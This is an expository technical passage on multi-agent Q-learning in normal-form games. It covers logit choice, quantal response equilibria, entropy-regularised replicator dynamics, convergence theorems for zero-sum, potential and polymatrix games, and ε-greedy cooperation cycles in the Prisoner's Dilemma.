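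In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) simulated ordinary Q-learners with logit choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The temperature was 1 and the step size 0.01. With γ = 0, the players settled around a point where each cooperates about 23 percent of the time. With γ = 0.8, they ended up in lasting oscillations.

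In one run with γ = 0.8, the players first cooperated almost constantly for about two million rounds. Under steady cooperation, the estimate for cooperating climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting would then be worth 17, but the players try it so rarely, and learn so little from each attempt, that its estimate stays far too low. The long cooperation therefore results from a lasting estimation error and is not an equilibrium. In Goll and colleagues' approximate model, which tracks the average change in the estimates, the oscillations start at a discount factor of about 0.75 for this temperature.

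### Why a Q-learner generally cannot play a mixed Nash equilibrium

At a mixed Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability gives the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. A Q-learner with accurate estimates therefore assigns these actions equal values. The logit rule depends only on the values, so it makes the actions equally likely, whatever probabilities the equilibrium requires.

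In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, each player chooses A 3/5 of the time, and both actions are worth 3.4. A Q-learner that estimates both values at 3.4 instead chooses A half the time. If both players do this, A is worth 3 and B is worth 3.5, so the estimates move apart and the players leave the equilibrium.

Always taking the action with the highest estimate does not help a player reach a mixed equilibrium. *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) objects that this choice jumps abruptly as the estimates change. Estimates based on random payoffs are almost never exactly equal, so the player nearly always ends up with a single action. A tie-breaking rule could choose A with probability 3/5 when both estimates are 3.4, but the player could set up that rule only if it already knew the equilibrium. A player that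 updates its action probabilities directly can at least store the probability 3/5, although later updates may move it away from that value.

Leslie and Collins therefore conclude that value-based learners cannot "generally" play a Nash equilibrium. Such learners can do so in ordinary matching pennies, because the equilibrium gives both actions the same probability. The logit rule also prevents them from playing a pure equilibrium exactly, because it gives every action some probability, but they can come close at a low temperature.

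### Quantal response equilibrium

The natural resting point for logit players is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Leslie and Collins call a Nash distribution. It is a profile of mixed actions in which each player's probabilities are the logit response to the expected payoffs that the others' probabilities produce:

*x*ᵢ(*a*) = exp(*u*ᵢ(*a*)/τ) / [sum of exp(*u*ᵢ(*b*)/τ) over player *i*'s actions *b*]

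Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is player *i*'s expected payoff from *a* when the other players follow their parts of the profile. Leslie shows that if the estimates in individual Q-learning converge, the resulting probabilities must form a QRE. At the limit, the expected change in each estimate is zero, so the estimates equal the true expected payoffs. Every finite game has at least one QRE at any positive temperature.

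A version of matching pennies shows how a QRE differs from a Nash equilibrium. The row player wins if the coins match, and the prize is larger if both show heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. Heads gives the row player 6*q* − 2 more than tails, and gives the column player 2 − 4*p* more. Both differences are zero at the only Nash equilibrium, *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/3. In a QRE, the logit rule instead requires

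ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (6*q* − 2)/τ and ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = (2 − 4*p*)/τ

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that equations of this kind have exactly one solution when, as here, one player wants to match and the other to differ. Solving them numerically gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Row shows heads (*p*) | Column shows heads (*q*) |
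|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.334 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| Limit of high temperature | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a temperature of 1, heads is worth about 0.60 to the row player and tails about 0.20. With this difference of 0.41, the player chooses heads 60 percent of the time. The larger prize makes the row player choose heads more often in the QRE, but it does not affect the row player's probabilities in the Nash equilibrium, because those only have to keep the column player indifferent.

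As the temperature rises, payoffs matter less and each player's choice probabilities approach equality. As it falls to zero, any limit of QREs is a Nash equilibrium. For most payoff functions, each Nash equilibrium also has a QRE close to it at low temperatures. An exception is the game in which two players choose between A and B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. (B,B) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone, but A is never worse than B, so each player chooses A at least half the time in every QRE.

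*Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that a player with *n* actions can gain at most τ ln *n* by deviating from a QRE, where τ is the common temperature. For two actions at a temperature of 1, the bound is 0.69. In the matching-pennies example, each player could gain about 0.16.

A small gain from deviating does not mean that every Nash equilibrium has a QRE nearby. In the stag hunt, both players choose A with the same probability *p* in any QRE, and this probability satisfies

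ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (5*p* − 3)/τ

At a temperature of 0.5, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.003, 0.67 and 0.98, which lie near the three Nash equilibria. At a temperature of 1, the only solution is about 0.06. The QRE near (A,A) vanishes at a temperature of about 0.73, because players choose B so often that relying on A is no longer worthwhile. Kianercy and Galstyan find such critical temperatures in coordination games generally. The Q-learner from the two-round example has a temperature of 1, so it cannot settle near the better equilibrium if both players use the rule.

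### The replicator equation with an entropy term

Probability updating and Q-learning are more alike on average than their individual updates suggest. If the steps are small, the expected change in the estimates leads to a differential equation for each action *j*:

d*Q*ⱼ/d*t* = α · (*u*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ)

The logit rule turns this into an equation for the probabilities. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that the growth rate of *x*ⱼ is the change in *Q*ⱼ minus the average change across all actions, divided by τ. Writing *ū* and *Q̄* for the averages of the payoffs and estimates, weighted by the player's probabilities, gives

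(d*x*ⱼ/d*t*)/*x*ⱼ = (α/τ) · [(*u*ⱼ − *ū*) − (*Q*ⱼ − *Q̄*)]

The estimates can now be eliminated. Under the logit rule, *Q*ⱼ equals τ ln *x*ⱼ plus a constant that is the same for all actions, so *Q*ⱼ − *Q̄* = τ(ln *x*ⱼ + *H*). Measuring time in units of τ/α removes the factor in front and leaves

d*x*ⱼ/d*t* = *x*ⱼ · [(*u*ⱼ − *ū*) + τ(−ln *x*ⱼ − *H*)]

The first part is the replicator equation. The second part compares −ln *x*ⱼ, which is larger for less likely actions, with its average, the entropy *H*. It raises the probability of actions for which −ln *x*ⱼ is above *H*, which pulls the player towards choosing all its actions equally often. At a QRE the two parts cancel for every action.

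Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003) presented such an equation in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*. The title borrows from biology, where selection favours successful types and mutation keeps bringing back rare ones. Hussain and colleagues describe the equation as the ordinary replicator equation for a modified game in which each player also receives τ times the entropy of its own mixed action.

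In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) had derived the same form for a slightly different learner, which adds each payoff to a running total that fades over time. Their entropy term is proportional to the rate of fading, so it disappears if the player never forgets. A Q-learner also forgets, because each step towards a new payoff discards part of the old estimate. Without forgetting, even a small lasting difference in payoffs would build up until the player almost always took the better action.

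For the stag hunt, the equation for the row player becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) · [5*q* − 3 − τ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

This equation differs from the one for a probability updater only in the last term, the entropy term. At low temperatures and moderate probabilities, the two kinds of learner therefore move in nearly the same direction on average. They differ more near pure profiles. When an action's probability falls to 0.001 at a temperature of 0.1, the entropy term adds about 0.69 to its growth rate, enough to offset a payoff disadvantage of that size. The term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so learners who start with some probability on every action can no longer settle at a pure profile. In matching pennies, it also turns the endless circles of the replicator equation into inward spirals.

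Leslie and Collins work with the values instead of the probabilities. In units where α = 1, their mean equation for player *i* is

d*Q*ᵢ(*a*)/d*t* = *u*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*a*)

where *u*ᵢ(*a*) depends on the other players' values through their logit choices. This is the starting point of the derivation above, so both equations predict the same probabilities. The value equation retains more information, however. A stag hunter with estimates of 5 for A and 4 for B makes the same choices as one with estimates of 4.2 and 3.2. Only the second pair can be correct, against an opponent who chooses A 80 percent of the time. Leslie shows that the value equation draws estimates towards such consistent combinations, a process that the probability equation leaves out.

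In Leslie's analysis the steps shrink to zero, so the random estimates follow the equation more and more closely. The other approach uses a constant step, so chance can eventually carry the players away from the equation's solution, as under the Cross rule.

Both equations require every estimate to adapt at the same average rate. Goll and colleagues point out that Tuyls and colleagues tacitly assume in their derivation that the player updates all its estimates in every round. Sato and Crutchfield, and later Kianercy and Galstyan, instead let players act many times with fixed probabilities before each update, so that the players can observe an average payoff for every action. Dividing the step by the chosen action's probability gives the same average motion while updating one estimate at a time.

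Ordinary Q-learning does neither. Its mean equation multiplies the change in each estimate by the probability of that action, so the estimates no longer drop out of the equation for the probabilities. In Goll and colleagues' simulations, players who started with the same probabilities but different overall levels of estimates followed different paths. With γ = 0.8, some players who started with low estimates went through long phases of cooperation, but none who started with high estimates did.

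## Where individual Q-learning converges

Leslie and Collins proved in 2005 that if both players in a two-player zero-sum or partnership game use individual Q-learning, their choice probabilities converge to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with probability one. Later results cover more players, but many concern only the differential equation for the average motion of the estimates. Convergence of that equation does not by itself guarantee that the random algorithm the players run converges.

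### The two-player theorem

The theorem holds for any fixed positive temperature, provided the reference steps shrink at the usual rate. The proof in Leslie's thesis also requires the estimates to stay bounded, which Donmez and Sayin's cap on the step guarantees.

A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one QRE at a given temperature, so the starting estimates and early luck do not affect where the players end up. A partnership game can have several QREs. Leslie's argument then requires the number to be finite or countable, and it does not determine which one the players reach. His thesis proves the zero-sum case in full and only sketches the partnership case.

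### From random updates to a differential equation

The proof uses stochastic approximation, a method for analysing random processes whose steps shrink over time. For player *i* and action *a*, the update has the form

change in *Q*ᵢ(*a*) = α · [*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*a*) + noise]

Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected payoff from *a* against the others' current choice probabilities, and the noise has mean zero whatever has happened so far. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the combined effect of all noise after period *n* vanishes as *n* grows. The estimates therefore follow the equation d*Q*/d*t* = *u* − *Q* more and more closely.

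Each step of size α advances the equation's time by α. If α is 1/*n* in period *n*, roughly ln *n* units of that time pass in *n* periods. Ten units take about 22,000 periods of play, and twenty units take about 485 million. Learning in the game can therefore be very slow to converge even when the equation converges quickly.

Leslie and Collins use results by Benaïm and Pemantle to connect the algorithm to the equation. If all solutions of the equation approach the same point and the algorithm's estimates stay bounded, the algorithm converges to that point with probability one. If a point or cycle attracts only nearby solutions, the algorithm converges to it with positive probability, as long as the algorithm can get close enough. The algorithm has no chance of converging to an unstable rest point if noise keeps pushing it in every direction.

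When there are several rest points, the algorithm may not converge even if every exact solution does, because small errors could carry it from one rest point to the next and back again. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain how a Lyapunov function rules this out for a related learning rule. Such a function decreases along every solution that is not already at rest. If its values at the rest points contain no interval, the algorithm cannot keep moving between them forever.

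The first step in Leslie's proof is to show that the estimates become consistent with some mixed action of the opponent. In the stag hunt, where A is worth 1 + 4*p* and B is worth 4 − *p*, consistent estimates satisfy *Q*(A) + 4*Q*(B) = 17. A player with *Q*(A) = 5 and *Q*(B) = 4 has a total of 21, which is 4 too high. Under the differential equation, this excess shrinks in proportion to e^(−*t*), whatever the opponent does, and falls to 0.2 after three units of time.

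Once the estimates are consistent, the mixed actions π that they correspond to follow the smoothed best-response equation

dπᵢ/d*t* = βᵢ(π) − πᵢ

where βᵢ(π) is player *i*'s logit response to the others' mixed actions. Each player moves straight towards its smoothed best response. For two-player zero-sum games, a suitable Lyapunov function is the sum over both players of

max over μ of [*u*ᵢ(μ, π₋ᵢ) + τ*H*(μ)] − [*u*ᵢ(π) + τ*H*(πᵢ)]

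Here π₋ᵢ is the opponent's mixed action, and the maximum is over player *i*'s mixed actions μ. Each term measures how much a player could gain by switching to its smoothed best response, if its objective were its payoff plus τ times the entropy of its mixed action. The sum is zero only at a QRE. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs *u*ᵢ(π) cancel, and the remaining terms shrink at least as fast as e^(−*t*).

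In a partnership game, all players receive the same payoff. This payoff plus τ times the sum of the players' entropies rises along every solution until the players reach a QRE, because a player who moves towards its smoothed best response increases the shared payoff plus τ times its own entropy.

### Storing probabilities as well as estimates

An earlier algorithm by Leslie and Collins, published in 2003, converges in partnership games with any number of players. Each player stores both an estimate and a probability for every action. After each period it makes two updates:

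new *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + μ · (*u* − *Q*(*a*)), for the action it took

new *x* = *x* + λ · (β(*Q*) − *x*), for the whole list of probabilities

In these formulas μ and λ are step sizes, and β(*Q*) is the logit response to the estimates. Both steps shrink, but λ shrinks faster, so λ/μ goes to zero. Eventually the probabilities hardly change while the estimates adjust. The estimates become accurate, and the probabilities then follow the smoothed best-response equation directly. The rule also converges in two-player zero-sum games. It does not need to divide steps by probabilities, because even the estimates for rare actions have time to become accurate.

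Leslie tested whether the separate speeds mattered in rock-scissors-paper, using a version of the algorithm in which a whole population shares one set of estimates. The temperature was 0.2 and each run lasted 500,000 periods. When both step sizes were *n*^(−0.8), the probabilities kept circling the equilibrium because the estimates lagged behind the true values. When he used *n*^(−0.7) for the estimates and 1/*n* for the probabilities, play spiralled in towards the equilibrium. By the end of that run, the step size for the probabilities was about fifty times smaller than the one for the estimates.

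### Games in which the players cycle

Neither algorithm converges in every game. Shapley devised the following variant of rock-scissors-paper to show that an older learning rule, fictitious play, can fail to converge. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
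| **3** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At (1,2) the row player wins, so the column player does better by switching to 3. The row player then wants to switch to 2, after which the column player wants to switch to 1, and so on through all six profiles in which somebody wins. In the only QRE, both players choose each action a third of the time. This QRE becomes unstable at low temperatures, as Cowan showed in 1992, and a stable cycle appears around it. A linear approximation near the QRE gives a critical temperature of 1/6. Leslie simulated individual Q-learning at a temperature of 0.1, and the players' probabilities cycled as expected.

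A game with only two actions per player can also produce cycles. In *N*-player matching pennies, the players sit in a circle. Each player gets 1 for showing the same face as the next player and 0 otherwise, except that the last player gets 1 for differing from the first. With two players, this is ordinary matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1. Jordan introduced the three-player version.

In the only QRE, everyone shows heads half the time. Suppose one player's probability of heads rises above 1/2 by a small amount *d*. For the player who wants to match it, heads is now worth 2*d* more than tails, and the logit rule raises that player's probability of heads by about *d*/(2τ). The deviation passes around the circle in this way and changes sign once, at the player who wants to differ. Working out when such deviations grow shows that the QRE is unstable if

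τ < ½ · cos(π/*N*)

where π is the number 3.14…. With two players the right-hand side is zero, so the QRE is stable at every temperature. With three players the critical temperature is 0.25, and it approaches 0.5 as the circle grows.

Leslie and Collins found that players can escape these cycles if they learn at different speeds. In their extension, the ratio of any two players' step sizes goes to zero or infinity, so from the slowest player's point of view, everyone else has already adjusted. Suppose the first player is the slowest in three-player matching pennies and shows heads more than half the time. The third player wants to differ from the first, so favours tails. The second wants to match the third, so also favours tails. The first wants to match the second, so now does better by showing heads less often. The reverse happens if the first player favours tails, so everyone's probability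 of showing heads approaches 1/2.

The extension also converges in Shapley's game, and Leslie's simulation confirmed this for individual Q-learning. Players can set their speeds without agreeing on them in advance. Each uses the step *n*^(−ρ) and draws the exponent ρ at random between 0.5 and 1, so two players will almost surely have different exponents. But the speeds separate slowly. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.9, the slower player's step is still about a sixteenth of the faster player's after a million periods.

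With three or more players, the proof requires that the faster players always settle at the same point for any fixed behaviour of the slower ones. Leslie gives the example of a matching-pennies game in which the first player has an apprentice. The first player and the apprentice each score only if both match the second player, who scores by differing from the first. The condition fails if the second player is the slowest, because the other two then face a coordination problem with several QREs. It holds if either of the others is the slowest. The condition also tends to fail in partnership games with many players, where the simpler two-speed algorithm works.

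### Results for more than two players

In a 2024 paper, Donmez and Sayin prove that their generalised rule converges to a QRE with probability one in zero-sum polymatrix games and potential polymatrix games with any number of players. Their theorem covers the algorithm itself, not just its differential equation. The rule is exactly individual Q-learning when no player observes the others' actions, so the theorem contradicts the view, which Chasparis repeated in 2025, that individual Q-learning has no convergence results beyond two players.

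For each player i, πᵢ is a weighted average of the player's past actions. These averages approach the set of QREs, and each player's estimates approach its expected payoffs against the others' averages. The players' current choice probabilities therefore approach the set of QREs too.

The proof extends the two-player Lyapunov functions to cover estimates that are not yet consistent. In the zero-sum case, the function is the sum over all players of

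max over μ of [*q*ᵢ(μ) + τ*H*(μ)] − [*u*ᵢ(π) + τ*H*(πᵢ)] + ‖*q*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ(·, π₋ᵢ)‖

Here *q*ᵢ(μ) is the payoff the player expects from μ according to its estimates, and the last term is the distance between the estimates and the correct values. For potential games they use

−φ(π) − τ · Σᵢ*H*(πᵢ) + 2 · Σᵢ‖*q*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ(·, π₋ᵢ)‖

where φ is the potential. The estimation error can temporarily push players away from higher potential, and the factor of 2 ensures that the fall in the last term outweighs this effect.

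In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from the other players. As π moves towards the current choices, the correct values therefore also move in a straight line, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to e^(−*t*). This fails, for example, if a player's payoff from A is 1 when two others both choose A and 0 otherwise. The correct value is then π₂π₃, the product of their average probabilities of A. If their current probabilities are *b*₂ and *b*₃, the error's rate of change includes the term (*b*₂ − π₂)(*b*₃ − π₃) as well as the decay.

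In the zero-sum case, the theorem would be false without a restriction of this kind. Shapley's game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The original players face the same payoffs as before, so they still cycle at low temperatures. The new game is not polymatrix, because the third player's payoff depends on the combination of the others' actions.

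For potential games, the restriction to polymatrix games seems to come from the method of proof. Instead of averages, one can track the current choice probabilities, which follow the replicator equation with an entropy term. Under this equation, the expected potential plus τ times the sum of the players' entropies rises except at a QRE, where it is constant. This holds for any number of players, with or without polymatrix structure. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) lists potential games among those where the equation was already known to converge at any positive temperature. The potential-plus-entropy function also appears to meet the conditions for stochastic approximation, which would extend the result to the algorithm, but Donmez and Sayin state their theorem only for polymatrix games.

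At a temperature τ of 0.5, the stag hunt has three QREs: one near (A,A), one near (B,B), and one between them, where each player chooses A with probability 0.67. The expected potential plus τ times the entropies is about 2.0, 3.0 and 1.9 at these QREs, respectively. The first two are local peaks of this quantity and attract nearby solutions. The third is a saddle point, which nearby solutions generally leave. If both players start with consistent estimates and the same probability of choosing A, then under the equation they move towards (A,A) when that probability is above 0.67 and towards (B,B) when it is below. In the algorithm, chance early in learning can move them across this boundary.

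Donmez and Sayin also simulated four-player games in which each player had three actions and played against all the others. They drew the payoffs at random, set the temperature to 0.25 and ran 50 trials of a million periods for each setting. The players approached a QRE whether or not they observed one another's actions, fastest with full observation and slowest with none. With partial or no observation, convergence was slower in potential games than in zero-sum games. The equilibria of the potential games were less mixed, so players rarely tried some actions and took longer to learn what those actions were worth.

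Traffic researchers had already studied related rules for many players. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010) applied a payoff-based procedure to drivers choosing among parallel routes, a game with a slightly non-standard potential function. Bravo discusses this model in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011). The general convergence results he gives for logit choice require a strong condition that becomes very difficult to verify as the number of players grows, and he shows that play can fail to converge in some games that violate it.

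*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) claims the first convergence result for multi-agent Q-learning in repeated games. Because the players' estimates depend on a finite record of past play, the players can learn to reward or punish one another. The relevant equilibria are therefore those of the repeated game.

### How much exploration forces convergence

Shapley's game and *N*-player matching pennies both become stable when the temperature is high enough. Hussain and colleagues show that the same is true of every game, at least for the differential equation. Their threshold depends on the influence bound δ, the most that one other player can change a player's payoff from a given action by switching. With *N* players, the equation converges to a unique QRE from any starting point with positive probabilities if every player's temperature satisfies

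τ > δ · (*N* − 1)

In the stag hunt, the other player's choice changes the payoff from A by 4 and the payoff from B by 1, so δ = 4 and the threshold is 4. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since the stag hunt has only one QRE at any temperature above about 0.73.

The proof rests on a property called monotonicity. Let *x* and *y* be two profiles of mixed actions, and let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be the list of player *i*'s expected payoffs from each of its actions when the others follow *x*. A game is monotone if, for all *x* and *y*,

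Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) · (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)) ≤ 0

This means that when players shift probability towards some actions, those actions do not become more attractive on balance. The stag hunt violates the condition, because A becomes better as both players choose it more often. Adding τ times the entropy to each player's payoff makes an action less attractive the more often the player chooses it. Above the threshold, this effect is strong enough to make the modified game strictly monotone. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the QRE to the current probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, then falls until the players reach the QRE.

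If the original game is already monotone, any positive temperature is enough. This covers zero-sum polymatrix games, where the sum above is exactly zero, and potential games with a concave potential. The same is true if the inequality holds after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive weight. For example, the payoffs in the matching-pennies game with a larger prize for heads do not add up to zero, but weights of 1/6 for the row player and 1/4 for the column player make their incentives exactly opposed.

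The factor *N* − 1 makes the general threshold grow with the number of players, but it counts everyone in the game, including players who have no effect on one another. A sharper condition follows from counting only those who do. Suppose that at most *d* other players affect any one player's payoff, and compare two sets of estimates that differ by at most *c*. The logit rule then shifts at most *c*/(2τ) of any player's probability from some actions to others. Each such shift changes a neighbour's expected payoffs by at most δ*c*/(2τ), so the expected payoffs differ by at most *d*δ*c*/(2τ) in total. This is smaller than *c* whenever

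τ > δ · *d*/2

In that case, the difference between any two solutions of the value equation shrinks to zero, and there is only one QRE. Every solution converges to the same point, so the algorithm also converges to it with probability one, provided that its estimates stay bounded and its step sizes shrink in the usual way.

In *N*-player matching pennies, each player's payoff depends on just one other player, so *d* = 1, and δ is also 1. The table compares the two sufficient conditions with the temperature below which the QRE is unstable.

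| Players | QRE unstable below | Sufficient: δ*d*/2 | Sufficient: δ(*N* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never unstable | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 99 |

Adding players to this circle therefore requires at most a small increase in temperature, whereas the general threshold rises without limit. The temperature required by the sharper condition depends on how many others each player interacts with, so if everyone affects everyone else, *d* equals *N* − 1 and that temperature also rises with the number of players.

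*Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) studies this question on random networks. If each pair of players interacts with probability *p*, a player has *p*(*N* − 1) neighbours on average. With 1,001 players and *p* = 0.01, that is 10 neighbours, compared with 1,000 if everyone interacted. The condition τ > δ*d*/2 depends on the player with the most neighbours, who will have somewhat more than 10 but far fewer than 1,000. If *p* stays fixed as more players join, the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and so does the temperature that this condition requires.

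Players in a game that is only nearly zero-sum may never settle down, but they can still stay close to a QRE. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain and colleagues consider a game in which every player's gain from changing its mixed action differs by less than ε from the gain in some zero-sum polymatrix game. They prove that under the differential equation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that zero-sum game's QRE eventually falls to at most

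*N* · ε/τ

where τ is the lowest temperature among the players. A higher temperature tightens this bound, because the players respond less to the payoff differences between the two games.

### The price of a high temperature

A higher temperature makes play more stable, but it can move the QRE further from a Nash equilibrium. The bound of τ ln *n* that Hussain and colleagues give for a player's gain from deviating follows from the entropy term. A player's mixed action *x*ᵢ in a QRE maximises its expected payoff plus τ times its entropy. If it switched to another mixed action *y*ᵢ, its payoff could therefore rise by at most the fall in that second term:

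gain in payoff ≤ τ · [*H*(*x*ᵢ) − *H*(*y*ᵢ)] ≤ τ · ln *n*

The last step uses the fact that entropy lies between 0 and ln *n* for a player with *n* actions.

At the temperature that guarantees convergence in any game, this bound becomes δ(*N* − 1) ln *n*, which is often too large to be informative. In three-player matching pennies the bound is 1.39, although no player can gain more than 1 by switching. The actual loss in that game is zero, because the QRE is also the Nash equilibrium at every temperature.

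In the stag hunt at a temperature of 4, each player chooses A about 45 percent of the time and earns about 3.2, less than at either pure equilibrium. Each could gain 0.33 by always choosing B. At a temperature of 0.5, players at the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) near (A,A) earn about 4.87 each and could gain only 0.04 by deviating. But they may end up near (B,B), depending on how they start and on chance.

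Stability can also lower payoffs when the QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, players who randomize independently at the QRE choose the same action a third of the time and both get nothing, so their payoffs add up to 2/3 on average. When players cycle through the six profiles in which one of them wins, their payoffs add up to 1 in every period.

Hussain and colleagues prove a more general result for polymatrix games. A player's regret is how much more it could have earned by always using its best fixed mixed action. If the players' time-averaged play converges to a Nash equilibrium and their combined regret per period goes to zero, their combined long-run payoff is at least as high as at that equilibrium, even if play itself never converges. This holds, for example, in monotone polymatrix games under the replicator equation, which corresponds to Q-learning at zero temperature.

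They then simulated Q-learning at different temperatures in 35 random games, with five or seven players and five actions each. In most games, the players' combined payoff fell as the temperature rose. Because this measure adds up everyone's payoffs, one player may consistently do worse than at the equilibrium even when the group does better.

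## Q-learning with random experiments in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The convergence results for individual Q-learning rely on the logit rule, under which a small change in the estimates changes behaviour only slightly. Many Q-learners instead use ε-greedy choice, taking the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and an action chosen uniformly at random with probability ε. Two such players can cooperate most of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

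### Why behaviour jumps

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If ε is 0.1, a player takes the action with the higher estimate 95 percent of the time, however close the estimates are. When the estimate for cooperating drops from just above the estimate for defecting to just below it, the probability of cooperating falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Under the logit rule, this probability would stay close to one half.

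Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning*, point out that the link between logit Q-learning and the replicator equation therefore does not carry over. The average motion of the estimates follows a different equation for each combination of preferred actions. Suppose the discount factor is zero and both players prefer to cooperate. With time measured in units of 1/α periods, where α is the step size, each player's estimates follow

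d*Q*(C)/d*t* = 0.95 · (2.85 − *Q*(C)) and d*Q*(D)/d*t* = 0.05 · (3.85 − *Q*(D))

The numbers 2.85 and 3.85 are the expected payoffs against someone who cooperates 95 percent of the time. If both prefer to defect, the equations become

d*Q*(C)/d*t* = 0.05 · (0.15 − *Q*(C)) and d*Q*(D)/d*t* = 0.95 · (1.15 − *Q*(D))

These players do not divide the step by the action's probability, so their estimate for the preferred action adapts 19 times as fast as their estimate for the other action.

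### Which games settle down

Wunder and colleagues analyzed such equations for all two-player, two-action games without tied payoffs. Whether play settles depends largely on whether some non-equilibrium profile gives both players more than the equilibrium does, or more than the equilibrium with the lowest payoffs if there are several.

| Pure equilibria | Does a non-equilibrium profile pay both players more? | Example | Long-run behaviour |
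|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Matching pennies | Converges to the mixed equilibrium |
| None | Yes | Spoiled Child: a parent spoils or punishes a child, who behaves or misbehaves | Never converges |
| Two | No | Bach or Stravinsky: two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones | Converges to a pure equilibrium |
| Two | Yes | Chicken: each player wants to be aggressive, but both lose if both are | Depends on the starting estimates |
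| One, with a dominant action | No | Deadlock: mutual defection pays more than mutual cooperation | Converges to the equilibrium |
| One, with a dominant action | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Depends on the starting estimates |

The stag hunt is in the same class as Bach or Stravinsky, because neither mismatched profile is better for both players. In matching pennies, ε-greedy players can approach the mixed equilibrium by repeatedly switching their preferred action while the two estimates stay nearly equal. The results concern the limit of very small steps, and Wunder and colleagues only sketch the proofs.

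### How both players return to cooperation

The table below follows two players with a step size of 0.1, an experiment rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of zero. Both initially prefer to cooperate. In period 1 the row player randomly experiments with defecting, and neither player experiments in the next six periods.

| Period | Actions (row, column) | Row: *Q*(C) | Row: *Q*(D) | Column: *Q*(C) | Column: *Q*(D) |
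|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| 1 | D, C | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| 2 | D, C | 2.90 | 3.03 | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| 3 | D, D | 2.90 | 2.83 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| 4 | C, D | 2.61 | 2.83 | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| 5 | D, D | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| 6 | D, D | 2.61 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 2.29 |
| 7 | C, C | 2.65 | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.29 |

The row player receives 4 from the experiment, which makes defecting look better, so it defects again in period 2. The column player receives 0 twice and switches to defecting. Mutual defection gives each player only 1, so the estimates for defecting fall quickly.

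The estimates for cooperating hardly change, because the players rarely cooperate during this phase. These estimates mostly reflect payoffs from the time when the other player cooperated too. In period 4 the row player goes back to cooperating while the other player defects and receives 0, but this lowers its estimate only to 2.61. After period 6, both players have a higher estimate for cooperating than for defecting. They switch in the same period and each receive 3, which seems to confirm the outdated estimates. If only one had switched, it would have received 0.

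Cooperation now lasts until experiments make defecting look attractive again. If the row player's estimate for cooperating returns to 2.9, four successful experiments with defection will raise its estimate for defecting above 2.9. The row player tries defecting about once every 20 periods, so this takes around 80 periods, or fewer if the column player's experiments lower the row player's estimate for cooperating.

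Mutual defection lasts only if the players expect little enough from cooperating. Suppose both of a player's estimates equal *q* while the other player defects. Defecting remains the preferred action if its estimate falls more slowly, which requires

0.95 · (1.15 − *q*) > 0.05 · (0.15 − *q*)

or *q* below about 1.21. Players who start with low enough estimates therefore defect for good, while those who start high may never get there.

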